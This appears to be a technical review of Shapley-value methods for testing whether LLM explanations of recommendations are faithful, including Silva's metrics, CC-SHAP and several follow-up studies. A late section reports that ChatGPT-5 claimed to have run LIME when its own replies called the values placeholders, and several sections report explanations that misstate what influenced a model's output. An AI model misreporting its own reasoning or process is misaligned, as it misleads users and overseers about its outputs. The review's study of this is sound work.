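*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes the strongest claim, that Shapley values can be provably misleading about which inputs mattered. Under its definitions, a set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper shows that irrelevant inputs can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant inputs can have Shapley values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley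 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes/no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's small models shows how this happens. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output equals x2, and if x1 is 0, the output equals x3. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, the output is 0. The values of x1 and x2 guarantee that output, so x3 is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output over all possible values of the inputs outside S, with the inputs in S fixed. With nothing fixed, the average is 1/2. Fixing only x3 at 1 raises it to 3/4, because x3 would matter if x1 were 0. The full formula gives x3 a Shapley value of 1/8, although x3 had no role in the output.

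The objection therefore holds only if importance means relevance in this sense and v averages over inputs the model did not receive. Later work in the same line attributes the problem to v. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) still calls Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, and suggests as one reason that they count sets of inputs that should be excluded. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula and proposes new value functions that remove some or all of the problems. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a value function that depends on whether the fixed inputs are sufficient. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values in the example become 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 0 for x3. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a corrected score be zero if and only if the input is irrelevant.

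Silva's v looks similar, but a sufficient set stays sufficient when more inputs are fixed, whereas an LLM may recommend *The Godfather* from two films and drop it when a third is added. The negative values in the example prove that this happened. If adding films could never remove the target, a film would have a positive value exactly when it belonged to some minimal set that produces the target, and the objection would fail.

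Adding a film can also remove the target from the recommendations, so a film's positive and negative effects can cancel. *Null importance* (2026) makes this point about a related value function. For example, suppose a recommender recommends the target from C alone, from A and B, from B and C, and from all three films, but not from the empty list, A alone, B alone, or A and C. Adding A to B causes the target to be recommended, and adding A to C stops it from being recommended. These effects have equal weights and A has no effect in the other cases, so its Shapley value is 0, while B and C get 1/2 each. An explanation that cited A would look wrong, even though A and B together are enough for the recommendation and neither is enough alone.

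The objection is therefore partly right, because a Shapley value of zero does not prove that a film had no influence. The tester can check by counting how many of the film's 32 comparisons change v. But the definition of relevance is less suitable than the Shapley value for a film that only ever pushes the target out of the recommendations. Such a film belongs to no minimal set that produces the target, so it would count as irrelevant, although it clearly affects what the model recommends. Its Shapley value is negative, which correctly reflects that effect.

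### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that if an attribution method satisfies efficiency and linearity, someone who sees only the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model would react to a change in one input. The theorem assumes that the input can vary within a small range around its actual value, that the method also uses the model's behaviour outside this range, and that the model is flexible enough to behave independently in the two regions. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the actual input fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if, near the actual input, one model's output rises as the input increases and the other's falls.

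The result extends beyond contrived models. For a family of simple polynomials, the sign of the attribution is provably wrong at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks trained on tabular and image data, SHAP, the best-known Shapley method in machine learning, was close to random guessing both at telling whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Gradients and LIME did better on some simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

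The theorem does not cover films that are either present or absent, because they have no range of nearby values. The only alternative to a film's actual value is absence, which the Shapley calculation already uses. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values, so the theorem could become relevant if the prompt gave each film a rating from 0 to 10 and we wanted to know what a slightly different rating would do.

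One number is still not enough to answer every question about an item, which is a more basic problem. They criticise a study of clinical trials that read Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the outcome. The example of A, B and C shows that the same inference can fail for films. They advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. The tester has already made these queries and stored the 64 replies. To find out whether deleting *Thelma & Louise* would have removed *The Godfather*, the tester can look up the reply to the other five films.

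### The question a Shapley value does answer

With a 0/1 value function, an item's Shapley value has an exact meaning. If the films are added one at a time in random order, it is the probability that adding the item brings the target into the recommendations, minus the probability that adding it pushes the target out. The difference is +45 percentage points for both *Thelma & Louise* and *The Godfather*, and −25 points for *Terminator 2*.

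The Shapley value describes an item's overall tendency across partial lists, most of which the user never submitted. In a list of six, a film comes last in only one sixth of the orders, and only those orders show what it adds to the rest of the actual list. An explanation such as "because you liked *Thelma & Louise*" could mean that the film tended to make the recommendation more likely, that it would have been enough alone, or that the model would have chosen differently without it. The Shapley value tests the first reading. Testing the second requires the model's reply to that film alone, and testing the third requires its reply to the full list with the film removed (leave-one-out).

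## How is an explanation scored against the Shapley values?

Before comparing an explanation with the Shapley values, the tester has to work out how much weight it gives each item. Silva's two methods, matching titles and asking an LLM for a ranking, rely on what a reader can see. CC-SHAP instead traces the explanation's words back to the input.

### Matching titles

For each input item, a program records 1 if the item's title appears in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. If the list contains items 1, 2 and 3, and the explanation says that the target resembles items 1 and 3, the results are 1, 0 and 1. This takes little compute, and the same text always gives the same result.

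The program misses items that an explanation refers to without using their exact names. Silva acknowledges that small differences in spelling may have lowered some scores. If Mixtral had written "the three horror films you disliked" instead of naming them, any reader would have understood, but the program would have recorded three zeros. The program can also count items that the explanation never cites. If a user's list includes *Scream* and the target item is *Scream 2*, the program will count every explanation that names the target as citing *Scream*.

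Matching also does not capture the role an item plays in the text, so "because you liked *Terminator 2*" and "although you liked *Terminator 2*" both count as citations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out the same limitation in their own test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. The test inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question, measures how far the model's answer shifts and checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word or its stem. They concede that this check misses synonyms and that an illogical explanation can score well if it contains the right words.

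### Asking an LLM for a ranking

Silva added the ranking to catch items that an explanation refers to without naming. GPT-4o receives the target item, the explanation and the six input items, and ranks all six by importance. Silva admits that GPT-4o's criteria are unclear, so the accuracy of the ranking is hard to guarantee.

The prompt contributes to the problem by asking GPT-4o to rank the items by "their importance to the recommendation", given the explanation, when the test needs their importance according to the explanation. GPT-4o may fill gaps in the text with its own view of which films resemble *The Godfather*. *XAI-Arena* (2026) gives some reason to distrust such views. It had LLMs rate the faithfulness of explanations produced with SHAP and LIME, and the ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with a test that removes the inputs in order of their stated importance and measures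 the change in the output. GPT-4o also ranks the items in its own explanations, since it is one of the models under test.

The prompt also requires a complete ranking, even if the explanation cites only one film or gives several films equal weight. In both examples that Silva prints, GPT-4o ranks the items in the order the explanation mentions them and puts the one uncited item last. The order of mention is a good measure of importance only if the explaining model gives its strongest reason first.

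A simpler question to ask an LLM is whether an explanation implies that a given factor influenced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ask this about many explanations. When GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, 85% of its explanations referred to traits or skills, 62% to age and none to gender. A tester could calculate the same percentages for films by requesting the explanation 20 times. This would give a graded measure without forcing a ranking, as long as the explanations vary between requests.

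### The three scores

Precision and recall use the citations and Silva's cutoff, so an input item is important if its Shapley value is larger than 0.1.

precision = important items cited / all items cited

recall = important items cited / all important items

If three items are important and the explanation cites two of them and nothing else, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. Neither score weights the items by importance, so an explanation can score high on both without citing the most influential item.

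Weighted coverage uses the ranking and has no cutoff. It takes the K items that GPT-4o ranks highest, divides each one's Shapley value by its rank and adds up the results:

weighted coverage = φ(1st)/1 + φ(2nd)/2 + … + φ(Kth)/K

Silva sets K to 3. If the top three items have values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, the score is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.067 = 0.617. Silva also sets a threshold of 0.5, based on the impression that explanations below it were highly unfaithful and those above it seemed more faithful. In the conclusions, Silva treats a score of at least 0.5 as a necessary condition for faithfulness.

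### *The Godfather*

Mixtral's explanation for *The Godfather* cites five of the six films. Four films have Shapley values above 0.1: *Thelma & Louise* (0.450), *Scary Movie* (0.433), *Scream* (0.383) and *Friday the 13th* (0.133). The explanation cites all of these except *Thelma & Louise*, so precision is 3/5 = 0.6 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75.

These fairly good scores don't reflect the explanation's two worst faults. It opens with *Terminator 2* (−0.250) and *Charlie's Angels* (−0.150), but precision treats negative values the same as zeros. It also omits *Thelma & Louise*, which lowers recall no more than leaving out *Friday the 13th*.

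GPT-4o ranked *Terminator 2* first, *Charlie's Angels* second and *Scary Movie* third, so the weighted coverage is

−0.250 − 0.150/2 + 0.433/3 = −0.181

This is close to the worst possible result, since only four of the 120 ways to fill the first three ranks from six films give a lower score.

However, the low score depends heavily on the order of the sentences. If Mixtral had mentioned the horror films before the action films, and GPT-4o had again followed the order of mention, the top three would have been *Scary Movie*, *Scream* and *Friday the 13th*. The weighted coverage would then have been 0.433 + 0.383/2 + 0.133/3 = 0.669. The explanation would have passed the 0.5 mark even though its citations, its omission and its two wrong reasons were unchanged.

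Precision and recall depend on how the cutoff treats negative values. *Terminator 2* influenced the recommendations considerably, but in the opposite direction to what Mixtral said. If "important" meant a value above 0.1 or below −0.1, all six films would qualify, and precision would rise from 0.6 to 1 and recall from 0.75 to 0.83. But Mixtral would then get credit for citing two films whose effect it got backwards.

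### *The Devil Wears Prada*

In Silva's other printed example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, said a user would not like *The Devil Wears Prada*. It explained that the user likes non-fiction about science, technology and engineering, while this book is a novel about fashion and relationships, and that the user had disliked other books about personal stories and relationships. The Shapley values here measure how much each book tended to make the model mention *The Devil Wears Prada* in its reply.

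| GPT-4o's rank | Book | User's opinion | Named in the explanation? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Case for Mars* | liked | yes | 0.717 |
| 2 | *Modern Operating Systems* | liked | yes | 0.100 |
| 3 | *Applied Cryptography* | liked | yes, title shortened | 0.017 |
| 4 | *What Not to Wear* | disliked | yes | 0.100 |
| 5 | *Raj: A Novel* | disliked | yes | 0.050 |
| 6 | *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* | disliked | no | 0.017 |

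The weighted coverage is 0.717 + 0.100/2 + 0.017/3 = 0.772. Silva presents this as a case where the explanation and the Shapley values agree. The printed recall is 1, but the precision is only 0.25.

The precision should be 1/5 = 0.2, because the explanation names five books and only *The Case for Mars* has a value above 0.1. A precision of 0.25 means that the program found only four of the five. It probably missed *Applied Cryptography*, whose full title in the user's list continues with "Protocols, Algorithms, and Source Code in C, Second Edition". Llama used only the first two words, so a search for the full title would have failed. The error raised the score here because the missed book was unimportant.

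The cutoff has a larger effect. The values come in steps of 1/60, so a value can equal 0.1 exactly, as it does for *Modern Operating Systems* and *What Not to Wear* (both 6/60). Silva's rule excludes them because it requires a value larger than 0.1. If the rule were "at least 0.1", both would count as important and the precision would triple.

| Precision | Value must be larger than 0.1 | Value must be at least 0.1 |
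|---|---|---|
| Four books, as the program apparently counted | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Five books, counted by hand | 1/5 | 3/5 |

Recall is 1 in all four cases. Computers also store fractions such as 1/30 only approximately, so a value that should be exactly 0.1 may come out slightly higher or lower. This rounding could determine whether an item counts as important. A cutoff of 0.11 would avoid the problem because it lies between 6/60 and 7/60, but it would still be arbitrary, so a tester should report the scores for several cutoffs.

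The weighted coverage also seems to depend on the order in which Llama lists the three liked books. Llama names them together, as examples of one interest, and gives no sign that one matters more than the others. GPT-4o put *The Case for Mars* first, apparently because Llama did. If Llama had listed the books in reverse and GPT-4o had kept that order, the score would have been 0.017 + 0.100/2 + 0.717/3 = 0.306. The average over all six orders is 0.509, barely above the 0.5 mark.

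### A perfect ranking can fail

Silva's dissertation does not discuss the next three weaknesses, which follow from its definitions by simple arithmetic.

The first concerns the 0.5 mark. Suppose all six items have the same influence, 1/6 each. No ranking can then be wrong, but the weighted coverage is

1/6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/36 ≈ 0.31

Every explanation of this recommendation would therefore count as unfaithful. The same happens if four items have values of 1/4 and the other two have 0, because the best possible score is then 11/24, or about 0.46. If three items have values of 1/3 and the other three have 0, the best possible score rises to about 0.61.

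Scoring is lenient when influence is concentrated. If one item has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, an explanation that ranks that item second, behind one with no influence, still scores 0.5 and passes. The score therefore depends on how influence is spread as well as on the quality of the explanation, so a model whose recommendations depend on a single film has an advantage over one that draws on the whole list, even if their explanations are equally faithful.

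### Random citations can score well

Precision and recall also need a comparison with chance. If an explanation cites films at random, its expected precision is the share of important films in the list, however many films it cites. For *The Godfather*, this is 4/6, or 0.67, which is higher than Mixtral's 0.6. The expected recall for five random citations out of six films is 5/6, or 0.83, which is also higher than Mixtral's 0.75.

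For *The Devil Wears Prada*, the expected precision is 1/6, or 0.17, so Llama's hand-counted 0.2 is slightly better than chance. It is also the highest precision possible for an explanation that cites five of these books. Mixtral's precision is three times as high as Llama's mainly because more of the films pass the cutoff. For the same reason, average precision can differ between films and books even if the explanations are equally faithful.

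Citing everything can inflate recall. An explanation that listed all six films would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67 for *The Godfather*, beating Mixtral on both. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) define a metric as gameable to the extent that a model can score well on it when its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced the output. They prove that a model can get a perfect score in this way on an earlier test, which, like recall, measures only whether explanations mention the influential words.

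Weighted coverage also has a chance level. When the six values add up to 1, a random ranking puts an average value of 1/6 in each position, so its expected score is again 11/36, or about 0.31. A score of 0.3 is therefore not evidence of partial agreement, because a ranking made without reading the explanation would do as well on average.

### Recall is sometimes undefined

If no item has a value above 0.1, recall is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. This can't happen when the six values add up to 1, since at least one of them must be 1/6 or more. It can happen if the model also recommends the target item when given an empty list, because the values then add up to 0. For example, a film may be so popular that the model recommends it whatever the list contains. All six values are then 0, and precision is 0 for any explanation that cites a film.

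The result also depends on how the tester sets v(∅), the value for the empty list. If the tester defines it as 0 instead of sending the empty list to the model, the first film added seems to produce the recommendation, even though the list had no effect on it. Each of the six films comes first in one sixth of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/6. All six then count as important, and an explanation that lists them all scores 1 on both precision and recall.

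Precision is also undefined when an explanation cites no items. Dropping undefined cases from an average, or counting them as 0 or 1, can change the average considerably. The tester should report how many cases are undefined and treat recommendations that don't depend on the list as a separate category. A faithful explanation of such a recommendation would say that the film is popular or widely admired, which can't raise any of the three scores.

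### Better scores from the same data

The simplest way to fix weighted coverage is to divide it by the best score any ranking could achieve. For *The Godfather*, the ideal top three are *Thelma & Louise*, *Scary Movie* and *Scream*, which give 0.450 + 0.433/2 + 0.383/3 = 0.794. Mixtral's result becomes −0.181/0.794 = −0.23. The best possible score for *The Devil Wears Prada* is 0.800, so Llama's result becomes 0.97. A list whose items all have equal influence now gets 1 instead of 0.31. The division fails only when all the values are 0, which can happen if the tester measures v(∅) and the original recommendation reappears. A random ranking would still score about 0.38 on average in both examples, so the tester should report that figure next to the result.

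Precision and recall need a random control, which cites the same number of items but picks them at random. This takes no further prompts, because the expected scores can be calculated from the number of important items and the number of citations. A tester can also compare cited items with uncited ones. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) does this for RecPIE, a system that recommends places and explains its predictions. Removing the places that RecPIE's explanations mentioned changed the predictions 1.71 times as much as removing other places. In Silva's examples, the films that Mixtral cited have an average Shapley value of 0.11, and the one it left out has 0.45. The books that Llama cited average 0.20, and the one it left out has 0.02.

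A correlation puts this comparison on a fixed scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the chance level. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues recommended using a correlation because it rewards an explanation only for mentioning influential factors more often than other factors. In their experiments, Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted influential words less often for common-sense questions (24.1%) than for sentence pairs (29.3%), which suggests that the explanations for the questions were more faithful. But the correlation between influence and mention was 0.083 for the questions and 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The explanations for the questions tended to repeat large parts of the input, so they mentioned almost everything, whether or not it was influential.

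If the tester also has a ranking, a rank correlation can compare it with the order of the Shapley values. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) uses Kendall's τ to compare full rankings by LLMs with a reference ranking. Kendall's τ is based on how many pairs of items are in the same order in both rankings. When the LLMs are asked for only the four most important factors, the paper counts how many of them are also in the reference's top four. A top-four list is closer to what a short explanation can express. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, another common version, for Silva's two examples.

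| Score | *The Godfather* | *The Devil Wears Prada* | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted coverage as a share of the best possible | −0.23 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of citation with Shapley value | −0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Rank correlation of GPT-4o's ranking with Shapley values | −0.77 | 0.71 | 0 |

Mixtral's explanation scores worse than chance on all three measures and Llama's scores better than chance, but how much better depends on the measure. Llama put the one dominant book first, and weighted coverage mostly measures that. The correlation with citation is much lower because Llama also cited four books with little influence.

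With only six items, a correlation is weak evidence about a single explanation. About one in ten random rankings would have a rank correlation at least as far from zero as Mixtral's −0.77. Matton and colleagues' questions also contained few factors, so they estimated the correlation with a statistical model that shares information across all questions in a dataset. A tester with about 100 users per task could do something similar and report one correlation per model and task.

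Correlations also depend on how long the explanations are. Siegel and colleagues found in 2025 that when influential factors are rare, a correlation falls more when an explanation mentions an irrelevant factor than when it omits an influential one, so it favours short explanations. They instead ask for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they compare the share of influential factors mentioned (recall) with the share of other factors mentioned, then combine the results into one score between 0.5 and 1. In Silva's setting this would add only a few explanation prompts per target item, since the Shapley values stay the same.

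None of these scores measures whether an explanation gets the direction of an item's influence right, which LLMs can get wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked LLMs that were classifying financial data whether each input had a positive or negative effect on their output, and compared the answers with SHAP values. Gemma 2 9B, which Silva also tested, was right 50.0% of the time on average, the same as guessing between two directions, and 57.2% when it also had to give reasons.

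To score direction, the tester could ask the ranking LLM to label each item as a reason for the recommendation, a reason against it, or not mentioned, and compare the labels with the signs of the Shapley values. Mixtral presented all five films it cited as reasons to recommend *The Godfather* and was right about three. Llama was right about all five books it cited, but this is limited evidence because all six books it could have cited have positive values.

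## What have these tests found?

Silva applied the test to GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model made recommendations for 94 film users, 100 Spotify playlists and 100 readers from the Book-Crossing website. For each of these, it named two items to like and two to avoid, which makes 1,176 explanations per model if every reply was complete. The models date from 2024 or slightly earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

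All four models received the same prompts at temperature zero. Silva argues that asking for the recommendation and the explanation in separate prompts does no harm, since it made no visible difference in the earlier user study. But that study measured what readers thought of the explanations, so it can't show whether a separate prompt makes the explanations less faithful.

The film and book lists include disliked items, but the playlists don't, so the model has to judge from the title and the other songs what doesn't fit. The book lists come from ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. A book counts as liked if the reader rated it above their own median, and as disliked otherwise, so someone who gives most books an 8 "dislikes" every book they rated 8. The test can still measure how such a label influences the model, but the list may give it a confusing picture of the reader's taste.

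### Do the explanations cite the important items?

The table gives Silva's F1 scores, which combine average precision and average recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Films to like | Films to avoid | Songs to like | Songs to avoid | Books to like | Books to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.744 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.614 | 0.226 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.677 | 0.453 | 0.468 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.349 |
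| Llama 3 70B | 0.712 | 0.582 | 0.632 | 0.366 | 0.233 | 0.376 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.659 | 0.554 | 0.355 | 0.426 |

GPT-4o comes first in five of the six columns and Gemma comes last in five. Film explanations usually score highest. The scores have no margins of error, so a difference as small as 0.661 versus 0.659 means little.

Silva's dissertation describes a more consistent pattern than its table supports. For books, explanations of items to avoid scored higher than explanations of items to like in all four models (0.456 against 0.226 for GPT-4o), although Silva writes that they scored lower in every domain. Mixtral led on books to like, where GPT-4o came third, and came last on films to like, although Silva ranks GPT-4o first and Mixtral second throughout. Books were not always the worst domain, since Gemma and Llama scored lower on songs to avoid than on books to avoid.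 Average precision was higher than average recall in 20 of the 24 cases, not in all of them.

These exceptions weaken the causes that Silva suggests. One is that the models are reluctant to be negative, so they leave out disliked items when they explain what to avoid. Llama's film results fit this. Its recall falls from 0.702 for films to like to 0.487 for films to avoid, while its precision stays at 0.72, so it cites fewer of the important films, but the films it cites are just as likely to be important. However, the playlists contain no disliked songs to leave out, yet F1 averaged over the four models falls more for songs (0.17) than for films (0.11). An explanation of why a song doesn't fit may describe the playlist as upbeat pop without naming a track, which title matching would miss. A general reluctance to be negative also can't explain why books show the opposite pattern.

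The other conjecture is that the models have more knowledge of films than of books. Silva says confirming this would take a separate experiment. Poor knowledge of books would probably make recommendations worse, but an explanation can still correctly identify what a bad recommendation was based on. This conjecture also doesn't explain the gap between books to like and books to avoid.

Two other causes are at least as plausible. Book titles often include subtitles and edition details, and the program seems to have missed *Applied Cryptography* for that reason. The models may also recommend the same famous books to almost everyone, in which case an explanation that cites the reader's list can't be faithful. In the user study, Silva found that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended films with high IMDb ratings more often (a rank correlation of 0.467). The corresponding correlation for films to avoid was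 weaker (−0.268). Counting how many of the recommended books the models also recommend when the list is empty would show whether they favor the same books regardless of the reader.

Even the high scores are hard to interpret because Silva found no comparable method to use as a control. If three of the six input items were important on average, an explanation that always cited all six would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than 20 of the 24 results in the table. The table doesn't give the actual share of important items, so it isn't enough to tell whether the models did better than citing every item.

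### Do they give the items the right weight?

Silva charts the distributions of the weighted coverage scores. The median is highest for films in most models. Songs come next, with a wide spread, and books come last. In every model, at least three quarters of the book explanations score below 0.5. As with the F1 scores, items to like score higher than items to avoid, except for books.

Missed titles can't fully explain the low book scores, because GPT-4o's ranking doesn't require exact names. The scores also don't prove that most of the explanations are unfaithful, because even a perfect explanation fails the test when all six items have equal influence.

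Mixtral comes second in four columns of the F1 table but tends to have the lowest median weighted coverage. Silva concludes that Mixtral cites relevant items without giving them the right weight. Mixtral's explanation of *The Godfather* is an example, although its weighted coverage depended on the order of two sentences.

The two measures also give different results for GPT-4o's explanations of books to like, which come third on F1 but have the highest median weighted coverage. GPT-4o may refer to books without naming them, which the ranking can capture. But GPT-4o also produced the rankings, and it may read its own explanations more favourably. Repeating the rankings with a different model would help to separate these two possibilities.

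Silva concludes that LLMs do not consistently explain their recommendations faithfully. The data support this, since many individual explanations, such as Mixtral's, clearly contradict the measured influences. But the data are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or which domain is worst.

### CC-SHAP: comparing two sets of influences

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced an earlier method, CC-SHAP, which avoids the problem of interpreting the text by measuring how the input influences both the answer and the explanation. It follows the same idea as Wiegreffe and colleagues' test, but uses Shapley values instead of gradients and applies to any task in which an LLM answers a question and explains its answer.

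The players are the tokens of the input, and the value function is the probability of an output token. CC-SHAP first estimates how much each input token j contributed to the answer, φ(j), and divides this by the total size of all the contributions:

r(j) = φ(j) / Σ |φ(i)|

The ratios keep their signs, so a token that made the answer less likely has a negative ratio. The method then computes these ratios for each token of the explanation and averages them to get one ratio per input token for the whole explanation. The final score is the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's. It is 1 if the input tokens contributed to both in the same proportions, and −1 if their contributions were exactly opposite.

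For example, suppose three input tokens have ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the answer. If their ratios for the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.93. If they are instead 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the explanation depends most on the token that counted against the answer, and the score drops to 0.30.

Parcalabescu and Frank draw a random sample of 2p + 1 subsets for p tokens instead of trying every subset. For an input of 50 tokens, that means 101 subsets instead of about 10¹⁵. Even so, one example takes about four minutes.

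The tests covered 11 open models: four versions of LLaMA 2, two of Mistral 7B, four of Falcon, and GPT-2. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The five tasks, with 100 examples each, included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

The agreement was weak. For explanations written after the answer, average scores on the three tasks in the main results ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. The chat versions of Mistral and LLaMA 2 scored higher than the base models they were trained from. Mistral's average rose from −0.08 to 0.18 on the sentence pairs and from −0.19 to 0.13 on the pronouns, and both sizes of LLaMA 2 improved on all three tasks. Falcon showed no clear pattern, and larger models were not consistently better. The method may explain some of the weak agreement, because sampling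 errors in the two lists of ratios tend to pull their similarity towards zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran seven earlier faithfulness tests on the same models, and the results differed widely. On the sentence pairs, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% across the tests. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on the five tests of step-by-step reasoning, because the changes that the tests made hardly affected its output. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the test that inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

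CC-SHAP would treat the recommendation example differently from Silva's test. If *Thelma & Louise* strongly influenced both the choice of *The Godfather* and the wording of the explanation, the CC-SHAP score would rise even though the explanation never mentions the film. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the explanation tells a reader what influenced the recommendation. Unlike Silva's method, CC-SHAP also requires token probabilities.

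### Reasons for buying groceries again

*Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe et al., 2026), a study from Walmart, compares the reasons that LLMs cite with the results of two standard attribution methods. The task is to predict which of a customer's earlier purchases will be in the next order. An LLM receives 28 features for one customer and one product, such as the days since the last purchase and the usual interval between purchases. It then gives a score from 0 to 1, names three features as its main reasons and writes a short explanation.

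The study also trained two conventional recommenders on the same features, a decision-tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network. It used TreeSHAP, a fast way of computing Shapley values for tree models, to pick the three most important features for XGBoost, and integrated gradients to pick three for the neural network. The test then replaced three features with their typical values, ran a conventional recommender again and measured how much its ranking got worse. A larger drop means the features were more useful for predicting what customers bought.

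The table shows the loss in NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when items the customer bought are nearer the top of the first five. A negative number means the ranking improved. The data come from Instacart, from a public dataset by the analytics company Dunnhumby, and from an internal grocery platform.

| Source of the three features | Instacart, trees | Instacart, neural | Dunnhumby, trees | Dunnhumby, neural | Internal, trees | Internal, neural |
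|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.0065 | −0.0061 | 0.0073 | 0.0008 | 0.0188 | 0.0263 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.0388 | 0.0376 | 0.0841 | 0.1562 | 0.1258 | 0.0840 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0361 | 0.0334 | 0.1117 | 0.1520 | 0.1470 | 0.0921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0116 | −0.0099 | −0.0151 | 0.0380 | 0.0735 | 0.0125 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0459 | 0.0253 | −0.0323 | 0.0183 | 0.0589 | 0.0243 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.0226 | 0.0144 | 0.0115 | 0.0131 | 0.1015 | 0.0810 |

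With the basic prompt, the features cited by GPT-4o and Gemini did worse than a random choice in five of the twelve comparisons. GPT-4o's best result was on Instacart, where the features it cited mattered more to the tree model than TreeSHAP's did. A revised prompt used more neutral instructions and added percentiles, which show whether a value is high or low compared with others. The revised prompt beat the random choice in all six of its comparisons, but beat the basic prompt in only three. Each dataset has only 100 test customers, so small differences are unreliable.

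On the internal data, the revised prompt improved the cited features on all 18 measures in the study, but GPT-4o's own predictions got worse, with NDCG@5 falling from 0.624 to 0.560. The LLMs described features accurately, and 99.6% of the numbers in 3,599 Instacart explanations matched the data, but they were less reliable at choosing which features to cite.

Cao and colleagues do not treat TreeSHAP or integrated gradients as the correct answer. A shop may use several recommenders and replace them over time, and the researchers want reasons that remain relevant across models. Scoring an LLM on agreement with TreeSHAP would reward it for imitating one model, which it never sees. Another reason for caution is that in four of the table's six columns, the attribution computed for the other recommender caused a larger loss than the one computed for the recommender under test.

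That doesn't show the attributions were wrong. TreeSHAP explains how the model reached a score, whereas the masking test measures how well the model predicts purchases. If TreeSHAP correctly identifies a feature that made the model's predictions worse, masking that feature improves the ranking, which the test counts against TreeSHAP.

For the same reason, the study doesn't test whether the LLMs' explanations are faithful. It changes the inputs to XGBoost and the neural network, but not to GPT-4o or Gemini. To test whether GPT-4o relied on the features it cited, a tester would have to change those features in its prompt and check whether its score changed.

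### What newer models say about their own inputs

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in this way, though not on recommendations or with Shapley values. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing, and score how important each part of the records was to the decision.

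The test removes the parts that the model ranked highest, in steps from 10% to 90%, and records how quickly the model's decisions get worse. The area under the curve is small if the model named the parts that mattered. The models' own numbers gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32 when each part was a whole field, such as the product name. Two methods that find important parts by changing the input and running the model again gave areas below 0.1. This comparison somewhat favours those two methods, because the test also works by changing the input.

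The models' numbers also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues asked for them directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with worked examples. Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. When asked how it had arrived at the numbers, ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and gave LIME's formulas, but several of its replies described the values as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and said that it had not run the full method. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

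The numbers were still somewhat useful for narrowing the search for important parts. Teofili and colleagues searched only the parts that a model ranked highest across the three prompts. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search and used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. This suggests that the models often include the right parts among their reasons, even if they don't weigh them correctly. The same approach might reduce the tokens needed to find the important films in a long list, but it could miss a film like *Thelma & Louise*, which Mixtral never mentioned.

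### Which results are comparable?

The scores from the four studies are on different scales and measure different things.

| Study | Model whose input changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | the LLM that explains | items in the explanation with influence on the recommendation |
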